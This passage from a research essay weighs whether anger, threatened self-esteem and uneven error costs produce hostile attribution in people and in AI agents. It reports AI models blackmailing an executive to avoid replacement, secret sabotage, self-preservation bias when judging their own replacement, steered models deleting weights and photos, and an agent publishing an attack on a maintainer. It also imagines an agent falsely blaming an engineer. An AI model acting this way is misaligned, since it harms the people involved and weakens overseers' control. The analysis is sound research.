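An insult from A or poor marks from B alone made little difference to the students, but an insult followed by poor marks roughly doubled the score. Anger made the students see hostility in a person who had given them some excuse to, but not in everyone.

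A raised prior would produce much the same table as overrating a warning sign, so the results don't show which of the two anger causes. In the seller example, the agent with the wrong prior also looked alarmed only when a seller demanded advance payment, and its estimate for everyone else stayed at 5%. The insult may have hurt the students' self-esteem as well as angering them, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

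A last experiment shows how much depends on who gives the slight. Liu and colleagues divided 82 students into groups by their taste in paintings and had an assistant insult all of them. When poor marks then came from someone in the student's own group, the average hostility score was 12.7, compared with 20.2 when they came from someone in the other group. When the marks were acceptable, the group made no difference. Every student had been insulted in the same way, so anger alone cannot account for the gap. The students also had expectations about outsiders, even though the experimenters had only just created the groups.

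### Emotional engagement and the link with aggression

A much larger body of research addresses the related question of whether children who make more hostile attributions are also more aggressive. *Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) pooled 111 studies with 29,272 participants. It found a modest link of 0.33 standard deviations, with 186 of the 219 results in the expected direction.

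They predicted a stronger link in emotionally engaging situations, and used the way each study presented its provocation as a rough measure of engagement. The link ranged from 0.23 to 0.44 for hypothetical stories, whether children read them, heard them or watched them on video. It was 1.33, a very large effect, for live encounters with a real child, but that figure is based on only three results from two studies with 57 children in total. Nearly 98% of all the results came from hypothetical stories.

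Other details fit the prediction less well. The link between hostile attribution and aggression was stronger when children read stories to themselves (0.44) than when they watched videos (0.23), although videos would seem more engaging. Hostile attribution was also no more closely tied to reactive aggression, the hot-tempered response to a perceived provocation, than to aggression in general.

The figure of 1.33 describes how closely attribution and aggression are related, not how much attribution there is, so even if it were secure, it would not show that anger produces hostile attribution. If a live provocation added the same amount to every child's attribution score, anger might have caused a great deal of hostile attribution without strengthening its link with aggression. The link could also grow stronger without any rise in average attribution, if live encounters bring out differences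 between children that stories leave hidden.

To find out whether anger raises hostile attribution, researchers must compare similar children who are and aren't angry. Verhoef and colleagues excluded measurements taken after experimenters had induced anger, because they were asking a different question. But they cite three experiments, including Dodge and Somberg's, in which inducing negative emotions led to more hostile attribution.

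### Automatic and reflective processing

Arousal is the body's state of readiness, with a faster heartbeat and higher blood pressure, and it can accompany fear or excitement as well as anger. *A Dual-Mode Social-Information-Processing Model to Explain Individual Differences in Children's Aggressive Behavior* (Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro, 2021) proposes that arousal switches people between two ways of dealing with others.

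In the reflective mode, a child notices what happened, interprets it, sets a goal, thinks of possible responses, weighs them and then acts. Interpreting what happened includes judging the other child's intent. In the automatic mode, the child goes straight from a first impression to a response by following learned links, such as "if frustrated, then fight", without judging intent.

Children use the reflective mode at moderate levels of arousal. They use the automatic mode when arousal is low, as in small talk with a bus driver, because it saves effort, and when arousal is very high, because they need to react at once.

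If this is right, extreme arousal replaces hostile attribution more than it produces it. Rocky, the boy who punched his therapist after a tap on the shoulder, may have had no opinion about anyone's intent until after the punch. A researcher who asked him a minute later might have recorded a hostile attribution that formed too late to cause the punch.

Several studies that Verhoef, van Dijk and de Castro review suggest that haste matters. Rejected, aggressive children proposed more hostile solutions to a conflict than other children when they had to give the first idea that came to mind, but not when they had to wait 20 seconds and consider alternatives. People who described themselves as aggressive spontaneously read more aggression into sentences about behaviour, but not when asked to think about the person's motives. In a detective game, aggressive children decided sooner whether another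 child had acted with hostile intent. Other researchers have linked a rising heart rate to more hostile attributions, though believing that someone has wronged them might well raise a child's heart rate.

The two arguments about AI can both draw on this account. Arousal determines whether a child reflects, which supports the argument from missing causes. But Verhoef and colleagues also hold that the content of the child's reaction comes from past experience. A child who has often been victimised learns different associations from one who has been treated well. Arousal only lets an existing hostile habit operate without correction. A machine could do the same without arousal if it had learned such a habit and answered without reflecting, for instance because its operator wants a decision in milliseconds.

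### Anger that follows the attribution

Hostile attribution can also cause anger. Someone who decides that a stranger pushed him on purpose may become angry as a result. Quan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hostile Attribution Bias and Anger Rumination*, describe a theory in which people prone to anger interpret ambiguous acts as hostile, the interpretation makes them angry, and brooding on the episode keeps them angry.

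A survey of 600 Chinese undergraduates found a correlation of 0.34 between proneness to anger and hostile attribution, so each accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other. The researchers fitted a statistical model in which anger leads to hostile attribution. But they measured both only once, at the same time, and manipulated neither, so the data can't rule out that hostile attribution leads to anger instead.

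It is more plausible that anger and hostile attribution increase each other than that only one causes the other. In the recall experiment by Liu and colleagues, the students were angry before they read about the ambiguous situations, which is evidence against anger being only a result of hostile attribution. If it were only a result, building an agent without anger would leave the bias in place.

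The extent to which aggression depends on attribution is also in doubt. AlMoghrabi, Verhoef and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Cognitive Bias Modification on Hostile Interpretation Bias*, pooled trials of exercises that train people to interpret others less suspiciously. The effect on aggression was significant only when people reported on their own behaviour, which suggests that they were saying what the researchers hoped to hear. With other measures the effect was small, and it fell to zero when one unusual study was excluded. The exercises may be too weak, but the result is also consistent with some aggression occurring without any judgement of intent. A harsh response from an AI agent would therefore be poor evidence of a hostile interpretation.

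### Hostile attribution in calm people

Hostile attribution probably does not require anger, since calm people seem to show it too. In most of the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis, children responded to stories about things that had not really happened to them, and those who attributed more hostile intent still tended to be more aggressive. Some of the children may have become angry on behalf of the character, but this probably does not explain most of a pattern found across so many studies.

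Puzzo, Hamid-Saifullah and colleagues (2026), in *The Independent and Combined Roles of Attentional and Interpretative Biases*, showed 67 adults ambiguous sentences paired with a hostile word such as "inconsiderate" or a harmless one such as "accidental", and asked how well each word fitted. People who favoured the hostile words also described themselves as more aggressive and antisocial. Participants judged the sentences before playing a game in which an opponent provoked them with blasts of unpleasant noise, so the experiment had not yet angered them, although some may have arrived in a bad mood.

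Studies of young children report very different rates of hostile attribution. In a Brazilian study, *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, just over two-thirds of four-year-olds made hostile attributions. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, young children gave hostile explanations for 15% of ambiguous provocations and harmless explanations for 58%. The wording of the questions probably accounts for part of the gap. The Brazilian researchers asked whether the character was mean, which may have prompted children to say yes, while the other researchers first asked an open question about why the character had done it. The Brazilian researchers also cite a theory that nearly all small children begin with hostile attributions and that most gradually learn to make kinder ones. If so, an AI agent might read hostility into accidents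 because it has not yet learned otherwise, whether or not anything has made it angry.

These results count against the claim that a person must be angry at the time to show the bias. If that claim were true, a designer could prevent the bias just by building an agent that never gets angry. Past anger could still play a part, since a boy who has been angry for years may develop a suspicious habit of mind and keep it on days when he feels fine. The results also don't show that calm people were wrong about the ambiguous acts, because most of the stories have no right answer.

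### Emotion vectors in a language model

Some AI agents have nothing that resembles anger. Representing anger would not help a classifier trained only on payment records or a reinforcement-learning agent trained only in a simulated maze. Language models, however, learn from human writing, and predicting what an angry character will do next requires some model of anger.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (April 2026), looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in 2025. All of them were on Anthropic's research team. They worked with the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. A concept often corresponds to a direction, or vector, in these numbers.

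To find the vectors, the researchers began with 171 words for emotions. For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to put up a fence. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it. The researchers then averaged the model's activations over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The "angry" vector therefore represented whatever distinguished angry stories from the rest. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations, so that the vectors would not pick up features of ordinary text.

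The vectors respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. When a user wrote cheerfully that a painkiller had worked and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was more active for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

The researchers tested whether a vector that tracks anger in a text also affects what the model does. They used steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model works. At a strength of 0.05, the added vector is about 5% as large as the typical activation, and a negative strength pushes the opposite way. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities. Steering with "hostile" while it read about an activity made it less likely to choose that activity, lowering the activity's rating by an average of 303 points on a scale like the one used for chess players.

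Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotion" for a pattern of behaviour that is modelled on a human emotion and driven by an internal representation of it. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

### What the anger vector did

Without steering, the "angry" vector became active when a user asked how to get young, low-income players to spend more on a game with gambling-like features. Activity rose as the model worked out what the request involved, and had fallen by the time it refused and offered other help. This resembles how attribution leads to anger, and the attribution was reasonable here because the user had described the vulnerable players.

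Steering showed that anger can also change behaviour. When users made implausible claims, such as that their paintings predicted disasters, steering the model towards anger made its replies harsher, meaning needlessly critical or negative, as did steering it towards fear or desperation. Harshness differs from hostile attribution, though, because a model can tell someone bluntly that he is mistaken without thinking that he means harm.

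Another test placed an early version of the model in a fictional company as an email assistant called Alex. In the scenario, Alex learns that another system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of trials. Steering towards anger at a strength of about 0.025 increased blackmail, but stronger steering reduced it. At 0.1, the model angrily told the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage over Kyle. Blackmail rose and then fell because more anger made the behaviour more destructive but less calculated.

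Calm and desperation had larger effects. At a strength of 0.05, steering towards desperation raised the blackmail rate to 72%, steering away from calm raised it to 66%, and steering towards calm lowered it to zero. Not every high-arousal emotion worked in this direction. Making the model less nervous also increased blackmail, because it acted with fewer moral doubts.

A few transcripts offer weak evidence of changes in how the model interprets other people. In one unsteered run, it considered whether Kyle might want to wipe it to destroy evidence, then told itself not to jump to conclusions. When steered away from calm, it described its replacement as murder in one run, and in the conversation about prophetic paintings it told the user he was having a mental breakdown. These are extreme readings of limited evidence. But the researchers chose the transcripts as illustrations, the last one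 involves no hostile intent, and Alex faces a real threat to its continued existence in the blackmail scenario.

Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure hostile attribution, which would have meant giving a steered model ambiguous provocations and asking how likely it was that each had been deliberate. They had suitable tools, since their 171 emotion words include "suspicious", "paranoid", "vigilant" and "hostile" as well as "angry". A functional emotion would be producing the bias if steering towards anger raised the model's stated probabilities, even for acts with clear signs of an accident, but not if it changed only the tone of the answers. They describe an earlier study by Zou and colleagues, which found that steering with emotions changed how often a model refused requests. That result does not show whether the model judged the people asking more harshly or had become less willing to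 take a risk.

### Whether the anger lasts

In Liu's study, students insulted by assistant A were also angry at assistant B, who had not insulted them. A model could make the same mistake only if something from the first interaction carried over into the second.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state in the model's activations, though they could not rule out one that their methods miss. Their emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and the same vectors apply to the user, the assistant and characters in a story. A person who receives terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors can change with the sentence. The researchers also trained a detector to identify emotions that a character felt but did not express. On test conversations like those it was trained on, it picked the hidden emotion from 15 options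 76% of the time. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples.

A language model can also carry an emotion forward by drawing on earlier text each time it produces a word. In two versions of one test, a user said that his marriage had been really good lately or that it had been really hard, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In the model's later layers, the "happy" vector responded differently to the party description in the two versions. The difference was greatest near the start of the description and still pronounced just before the model began its reply. An insult early in a conversation might similarly affect how a model reads an ambiguous remark much later, without any anger persisting in between. The researchers did not test this, but such a test would be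 a close equivalent of Liu's experiment.

Training also affects which emotions are likely to appear. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured the vectors just before it answered. Post-training increased "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "sad", and reduced "spiteful", "obstinate", "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were similar for neutral and upsetting prompts. Overall, the model moved towards less intense and somewhat more negative emotions. The researchers suggest this may reflect training against both flattery and defensive hostility.

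If emotions worked in the model as they do in people, its shift from spite towards gloom should make it more charitable, because Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards found that sad people give more weight to circumstances than angry people do. This is a guess about one company's model. Post-training made some angry states less likely by default, but the "angry" vector still works in steering experiments, so the model can still enter those states.

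Work on open models, whose internal activations outside researchers can examine, suggests that emotion vectors are common. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Steering with either the "hostile" or the "calm" vector moved all nine in the expected direction, whether or not they had been through post-training. The size of the response to "hostile" ranged from 18 to 3,752, but most of this variation reflects differences in how the models' activations are arranged rather than in the strength of the emotion. The tests measured the emotion, not any judgement that follows from it.

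Strong steering may damage a model before it reveals anything about the model's judgement. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three blinded raters agreed that steering a model along a line between joy and anger changed its tone as intended. The joyful text stayed fluent, but the angry text became garbled profanity. A model in this condition might rate every act as hostile, or give no usable answer. Researchers who steer a model to test for hostile attribution therefore need to check that it can still tell an obvious accident from an obvious attack.

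### Angry models in economic games

A less intrusive method is to put the model in a provoking situation and ask how it feels. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with a fairness game. One player divides 30 points between himself and another. An observer, who has 10 points and no stake in the division, can give up as many as 9 of them to wipe out the first player's earnings. The researchers put 4,068 agents running on four language models in the observer's role and compared them with 1,017 people. After seeing the division, the observers rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were.

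The models reported more negative emotions than people after unfair divisions, and punished more often. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models reacted almost as strongly to a 16–14 split as to a 20–10 one, and the price of punishment affected them less. In three of the four models, negative emotion also correlated more strongly with punishment than it did in people. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, against −0.19 for people.

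Of the four models, only those two reason at length before answering. On the dual-mode account of children, reflection should weaken the influence of emotion. The reasoning models' choices were more sensitive to cost than those of GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, but they were also more closely tied to the emotions the models reported. Written reasoning may allow a model to argue from its stated outrage as well as to question it.

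To test for causation, Wu and colleagues ran the game again without asking about emotions. Observers punished more when they were asked to report their emotions than when they were not, and this effect was larger in three of the models than in people. People also punished more after reporting an emotion than after answering a mathematics question on the same kind of grid, so the extra task does not explain the effect in people.

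A language model that has written that it feels very bad may go on to punish simply because the statement is now part of the text from which it predicts its choice, and in human writing outraged people tend to punish. Wu and colleagues note from earlier studies that telling a model "you are angry" can also change its choices. The reasons are probably similar. Such imitation could in principle include hostile attribution, because people who write in anger often insist that the other person did it on purpose, and a model that plays an angry character well may do the same. An operator who gives an agent such a role, or a user who draws it into a furious exchange, could then produce some of the bias without the system having any lasting emotion.

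The fairness game does not test this possibility, because the observer knows exactly what the first player did and has no reason to think it was an accident. The extra punishment shows that the model's choices changed, and perhaps that it gave unfairness more weight, but not that it interpreted anyone's motive differently.

Other common games have a similar limitation. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a review of how emotions affect play. Anger makes players more likely to reject a low offer in the ultimatum game, where rejection leaves both sides with nothing. But disgust, fear and sadness have the same effect, so a rejection is weak evidence of anger in particular. Fear also reduces trust when a player decides whether to give a stranger money in the hope of getting some back. That decision depends partly on a guess about the stranger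 and partly on how much the player is willing to lose.

A better game would sometimes change the first player's division at random and tell the observer only that this can happen. An unfair split could then result from greed or bad luck, just as the spilled milk could result from malice or clumsiness. The observer would estimate the probability that the split was deliberate before deciding whether to punish, and the experimenters would know the correct probability.

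## Threatened self-esteem and threatened goals

The insults in Liu's experiments may have made students suspicious by hurting their self-esteem as well as by angering them. Threatened self-esteem could lead to hostile attribution even without anger. Suppose a student who thinks he writes well gets a terrible mark. He can conclude that his essay was bad, which hurts, or that the marker has something against him, which leaves his opinion of himself intact. He therefore has a motive to believe the marker is hostile, regardless of the evidence.

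The best-known theory in this area is about violence rather than attribution. Baumeister, Smart and Boden (1996), in *Relation of threatened egotism to violence and aggression*, reviewed research on aggression and crime. They argued that violence most often results from "threatened egotism", a highly favourable view of oneself that some person or event challenges, and rejected the common view that low self-esteem makes people violent. On their account, people with inflated or unstable opinions of themselves should be the most prone to violence, because those opinions are challenged most often.

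### Self-regard, standing and goals

"Threat to the self" can mean at least three things. A threat to self-regard challenges someone's opinion of himself, while a threat to social standing challenges other people's opinion of him. Baumeister and colleagues also separate self-esteem from prestige, admiration and respect, which other people confer. A false rumour can ruin a man's standing without changing his opinion of himself. A threat to goals makes an agent less likely to achieve what it is pursuing or to keep operating. A flat tyre on the way to a job interview threatens a goal but implies nothing about anyone's worth.

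AI agents can face threats to their goals, since tasks fail and operators switch systems off. Some also have a kind of standing, for instance when a company keeps or drops an agent based on its users' ratings. Self-regard is much harder to find in software. How far the human evidence applies to AI therefore depends on whether the experiments threatened people's goals, standing or self-regard, and many threatened more than one at once.

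### A voice on the intercom

In Dodge and Somberg's 1987 experiment, boys judged other children's intentions in a series of stories. Halfway through, the experimenter left to fetch another boy. Over an intercom, the participant then heard this boy say that he disliked the participant and would get into a fight with him. The voice was a recording. When the participants judged more stories, the aggressive boys now attributed more hostile intent than the others.

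Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the aggressive boys showed the bias before the threat. In their summary, Dodge and Somberg describe a general bias among the aggressive boys, which the threat made worse. Orobio de Castro, Slot and colleagues (2003) report in *Negative Feelings Exacerbate Hostile Attributions of Intent in Highly Aggressive Boys* that the two groups did not differ until the boys heard the recording. If that is right, the experiment is better evidence for the argument from missing causes than Dodge and Somberg's summary suggests, though many other studies have found the bias in boys who had not been threatened.

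The recording threatened the boy's standing, his physical safety and perhaps his self-esteem. He also learned from it that at least one boy nearby really was hostile. Orobio de Castro and colleagues object that this information alone could have raised his estimates of hostility. They cite an experiment in which Graham and Hudley asked children to memorise sentences about provocations, some of them clearly hostile. The hostile sentences markedly increased hostile attribution in non-aggressive children, although nothing had threatened them. Dodge and Somberg had also chosen aggressive boys whom their classmates rejected, and rejected boys have more experience of real hostility that the recording could bring to mind.

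Orobio de Castro and colleagues therefore looked for a way to upset boys without involving a hostile person. They tested 57 boys aged 9 to 13, of whom 29 attended special schools because of severe aggression. Each boy judged four stories, then played a computer game for a prize he had chosen. Just before he would have won, the game stopped with an error message, and the experimenter told him he could not play again. The boy then judged four more stories. The researchers blamed the computer so that he would have no reason to blame himself or anyone else. In effect, they threatened his goal without threatening his self-regard or standing.

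Hostile attribution rose by 0.46 standard deviations in the highly aggressive boys and did not rise significantly in the others. All the groups had become angrier and sadder to about the same degree, so a bad mood was not enough by itself to raise it. The highly aggressive boys must have differed in something else, such as a learned habit of linking bad feelings with hostile people, as Dodge had proposed. The study was small, and the upsetting stage always came second, so boredom or practice may have affected the results. But it suggests that a blocked goal can make some people suspicious of others who had nothing to do with blocking it. The researchers expected the blocked goal to have this effect by causing negative feelings, so an agent without such feelings might lose the prize and judge the stories exactly as before.

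### Insults and aggression

The main experiments on threatened egotism measured what people did to someone who had insulted them. Bushman and Baumeister ran two, with 540 students in all (*Threatened Egotism, Narcissism, Self-Esteem, and Direct and Displaced Aggression*, 1998). Each student wrote a short essay on abortion and received comments that supposedly came from a fellow student. Half got praise, while the rest got low ratings and a note calling the essay one of the worst the reader had ever seen. Each student then played a reaction-time game in which the winner chose how loud a noise to blast at the loser.

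Insulted students chose harsher blasts for their critic, and those who scored high on a narcissism questionnaire chose the harshest. The questionnaire included statements such as "I am more capable than other people". Ordinary self-esteem scores did not predict how harsh the blasts were in either experiment.

These results concern aggression, and the insult was open, so the students had no ambiguous act to misread. Bushman and Baumeister asked about malice only in a pilot study with 20 people, who rated the harsh comments as far more malicious than the praise. Those ratings could be a fair judgement of someone who wrote such comments.

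In the second experiment, half the students played against someone who had not read their essay. Insulted students did not treat this opponent significantly more harshly than praised students did. If a blow to self-esteem made people see hostility in everyone, they should have. However, the opponent had done nothing that could be taken as a provocation, and in Liu's experiments too, insulted students became much more suspicious only of someone who gave them poor marks.

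Bushman and Baumeister also proposed that narcissists retaliated more because they found the insult more threatening. Narcissism correlated with perceived threat at 0.33 among insulted students who later faced their critic, and at −0.15 among those who later faced somebody else. Both groups had received the same treatment when they rated the threat, so the difference is probably chance, and the two figures together give little support to the idea that narcissists perceived more threat.

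### Narcissism and suspicion

Studies that did measure attribution link hostile attribution to vulnerable rather than grandiose narcissism. Grandiose narcissists are confident of their superiority, while vulnerable narcissists combine self-importance with insecurity and take offence easily. *Assuming the worst* (2019) contrasts grandiose narcissists, who expect admiration, with vulnerable ones, who may mistrust other people's motives. *Hostile Attribution Biases in Vulnerable Narcissists Depends on the Socio-Relational Context* reports that, in a test with 74 psychotherapy patients and 153 other people, hostile attribution was associated with vulnerable but not grandiose narcissism.

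When participants imagined ambiguous acts directed at themselves, the link appeared mainly when the act came from someone they were not close to. When they looked at pictures of events involving others, it appeared for scenes of accidents but not for ambiguous or openly hostile scenes. A high prior would not easily produce this second pattern, because a prior should matter most when the evidence is ambiguous. Vulnerable narcissists seem instead to have missed or discounted signs of an accident, and they were generally worse at telling the different kinds of scene apart. Nothing in the pictures threatened the viewer, so this looks more like a stable way of seeing people than a defence against a new threat to self-esteem.

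The finding is a correlation, and insecurity need not be the cause. Other researchers have described vulnerable narcissism as mostly a form of neuroticism, a general proneness to distress. A childhood full of rejection could also make a person both insecure and suspicious. *Why narcissists are more likely to be aggressive* reports one experiment, with 130 people, in which those prompted to take another person's perspective made fewer hostile attributions. The bias therefore depends partly on whether someone considers other explanations.

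| Study | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Somberg | A peer's dislike and promise of a fight | Attribution |
| Orobio de Castro and colleagues | Unfair loss of a game and a prize | Attribution, and the response each boy said he would make |
| Bushman and Baumeister | An insulting verdict on an essay | Aggression, with ratings of malice only in the pilot |
| *Hostile Attribution Biases in Vulnerable Narcissists* | None | Attribution, compared with personality scores |

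None of these studies lowered self-esteem alone and then measured hostile attribution. Threatened self-esteem plausibly produces hostile attribution in people, but the evidence for this is weaker than the theory's fame suggests.

### A goal without an ego

Suppose an agent's only aim is to move a company's records to a new database. An engineer cuts off its access without explanation. The agent knows that 95% of such cases are routine security changes and that in the other 5% the engineer wants to stop the project. If the change was routine, asking him will restore access in one hour. If he wants to stop the project, he will stall for eight hours, and going to a manager will then take another six. Going straight to the manager takes six hours either way.

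Trusting a hostile engineer wastes eight hours, and suspecting a harmless one wastes five. By the threshold rule, the agent should go to the engineer's superior only if it thinks the chance of hostility is above 38%. If it thinks the chance is 5%, it should ask the engineer himself.

If the project becomes twice as important, each lost hour does twice the damage whichever error the agent makes, so the threshold stays at 38%. Caring more about a goal therefore does not in itself justify more suspicion, but a deadline can. If the records must move within ten hours, trusting a hostile engineer means missing the deadline, while suspecting a harmless one still means only a delay. If missing the deadline is 24 times as bad as the needless delay, the threshold falls to 4%, and the agent should go to the manager.

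The agent should do so while still believing that the engineer is 95% likely to be innocent. Raising its estimate of malice from 5% to 50% would gain it nothing here, and would lead to a worse choice if there were no deadline. A proud human in the same job might well benefit from believing in malice, because it would spare his feelings if the engineer had cut him off for mistakes he had made. For the agent, its own mistakes are one more possible cause, and a useful one to know about because it can correct them.

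This reasoning assumes that what an agent stands to gain or lose doesn't affect what it believes. In real agents it may, as Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found with small language models. An agent can make this kind of error without having any self-regard.

If the company will stop using the agent after a failure that is the agent's own fault, the agent has a reason to say that the engineer sabotaged it, whether or not it believes this. Training that rewarded persuasive excuses could produce an agent that habitually makes such accusations. It is unclear whether the agent would also come to believe them. If it did, it would have something that works rather like wounded pride.

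### Models that face replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* tests of 2025 are the best-known experiments on AI agents under threat. Anthropic placed models from many developers in fictional companies and varied whether the model's assigned goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the company was about to replace it. The scenario of Alex, the email assistant that learns it will be replaced, comes from this line of work. Some models resorted to blackmail, and *Teaching Claude why*, also from Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time.

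The threats in these tests were explicit, so a model that concluded it was about to be replaced was right. The blackmail is evidence of how models respond to a known threat, but not of whether they would see a threat in an ambiguous message, such as an announcement that the company will review its software next month. The blackmail rates also did not measure what the models thought of anyone's motives. An executive can replace an assistant because a newer one is cheaper, without any hostility towards it.

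Self-regard is probably not the best explanation of the blackmail either. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026; the longer technical account) concludes that Claude's safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chat and did not prepare it to act as an agent. It suggests that the model therefore took the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in the fiction it had learned from. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. If the model had been defending its own identity, it should, if anything, have behaved worse under its own name.

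When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on fiction in which AIs behave well, blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although none of this material targeted the test scenarios. Even if the blackmail comes from stories, hostile attribution could still play a part, because the AI in a dramatic story may be suspicious as well as ruthless.

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. But *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer models from several developers taking other unauthorised actions in simulated workplaces, including secret sabotage.

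A different experiment combined an explicit threat with ambiguous evidence. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models test scores for an old AI system and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model judged the same scores twice, once in the role of the old system and once as the replacement. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system but switching when it played the replacement.

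Thirteen of the 23 models reversed themselves in this way in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning at length, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they played the old system, models often raised risks and switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement. Reversals were most common when the scores were close, and more reasoning reduced them. For one Qwen model, the rate was 76.6% in the version trained to answer directly and 33.2% in the version trained to reason.

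A role with something at stake can skew a model's judgement, especially when the evidence is ambiguous, as in hostile attribution. But the models were judging software, not motives. Both roles also gave them something to gain, so a model that argues for whichever side it is assigned would show a large skew without reacting to the threat of replacement in particular. The large differences between models suggest that the skew depends on training and isn't inevitable in any agent with a goal.

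### Criticism and rejection

A search found no experiments on whether insulting or criticizing a model changes how it interprets another party's motives. The closest work is *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), which found a direction in the internal activations of 25 open models that distinguishes painful situations, including humiliation and exclusion, from frightening or merely unpleasant ones. The direction responded when someone directed harm at the model, but not when the model saw a user suffer. These models therefore represent something like the difference between harm to themselves and harm to others, which a counterpart of threatened self-esteem would need.

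When Tagliabue and colleagues steered models along this direction, the models wrote about being worthless and having failed. This is close to the reverse of threatened egotism, in which a person rejects criticism and becomes hostile toward the critic. In 51 to 94% of trials, some Qwen models also pressed buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own, compared with at most 5% without steering. The researchers interpret this more as a breakdown in harm avoidance than as an attempt to escape pain. The models chose buttons but did not judge anyone's motives, so a rise in suspicion could have gone unnoticed.

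One real incident looks much more like hostile attribution. Scott Shambaugh helps to maintain matplotlib, a widely used programming library that requires a human to take responsibility for new code. He closed a contribution from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun under this policy. Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then published a blog post attributing his decision to insecurity. It wrote that he had felt threatened by its work and was protecting his "little fiefdom". The policy was an obvious harmless explanation, but the agent chose a hostile one instead.

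The agent's operator later came forward and published the file that set its personality. The file described the agent as important and as a programming "God", and included the instruction: "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." If the file is genuine, the agent had a sort of self-regard, because either a person or the agent itself, which could edit the file, had written it into the instructions. The warning about bullies is more like an expectation about others than like pride. Shambaugh puts the odds that the agent acted without direction at 75%, with the alternatives being that the operator ordered the post or that a human wrote it. Angry posts about gatekeepers are also common online, so the agent may have been imitating them.

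To separate these possibilities, researchers could give one group of agents harsh criticism of their own work, a second group equally harsh criticism of someone else's, and a third group neutral comments. A stranger would then reject each agent's next contribution for an unclear reason, and the agent would estimate the probability that the stranger acted out of hostility. If only criticism of the agent's own work raised the estimate, that would be a counterpart of threatened self-esteem. If criticism of someone else's work raised it just as much, hostile text would be enough to produce the effect, as it was for the children who memorised sentences. Repeating the test with and without the lines about importance and bullying would show how much of the effect an operator can produce with such lines.

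## Unequal error costs in evolution and in training

Evolved error management is the last of the four causes in the argument from missing causes. Developers can imitate it by penalizing some errors more than others in training. Whether this reproduces the human bias depends on whether a difference in harm between errors changes what people believe about others or only the risks they are willing to take.

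### Error management theory and hostile intent

According to Haselton and Nettle, natural selection favoured judgements that lean towards the less harmful mistake, even if they produce more mistakes in total. One of their examples is a long thin shape in the grass. Suppose sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and mistaking a snake for a stick is fifty times as bad as fleeing from a stick. Fleeing is then the better choice even when a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce the shape seen.

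They think other people were quite possibly the greatest threat to life in ancestral times. Someone who overlooked an enemy's intentions could die, while someone who wrongly suspected a stranger usually lost little. The theory therefore predicts that people will see hostility where there is none, but less so within their own group, where a false accusation starts a quarrel with someone whose help they need. Consistent with this, Liu's students attributed more hostility to a harsh marker from the other group than to one from their own.

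Haselton and Nettle review evidence that darkness makes people readier to stereotype other ethnic groups as violent but has little effect on other insulting stereotypes, such as laziness. General prejudice would not explain why the effect is mostly specific to violence. But people learn from experience and stories that dark streets are dangerous, so the finding can be explained without an inherited bias.

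The psychologist Roderick Kramer studied the "sinister attribution error", in which someone takes a trivial act as a sign that another person thinks badly of him or means him harm. He asked business students why a classmate might not have returned an urgent call the night before an exam. First-year students were more likely than second-years to conclude that the classmate did not want to talk to them. Haselton and Nettle explain this by arguing that newcomers have the most to lose if they fail to notice that others think badly of them, since rejection by a new village could once have been fatal. But newcomers also know less about their classmates, so they have less evidence against the unkind explanation.

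In another of Kramer's studies, students played a game that rewarded coordination. Those who thought they were on video and that their managerial skill was on display were more suspicious that the other players wanted to sabotage them. This is better evidence that error costs affect suspicion, because being watched raises the stakes without changing what a student knows about the other players. However, being watched may also threaten self-esteem.

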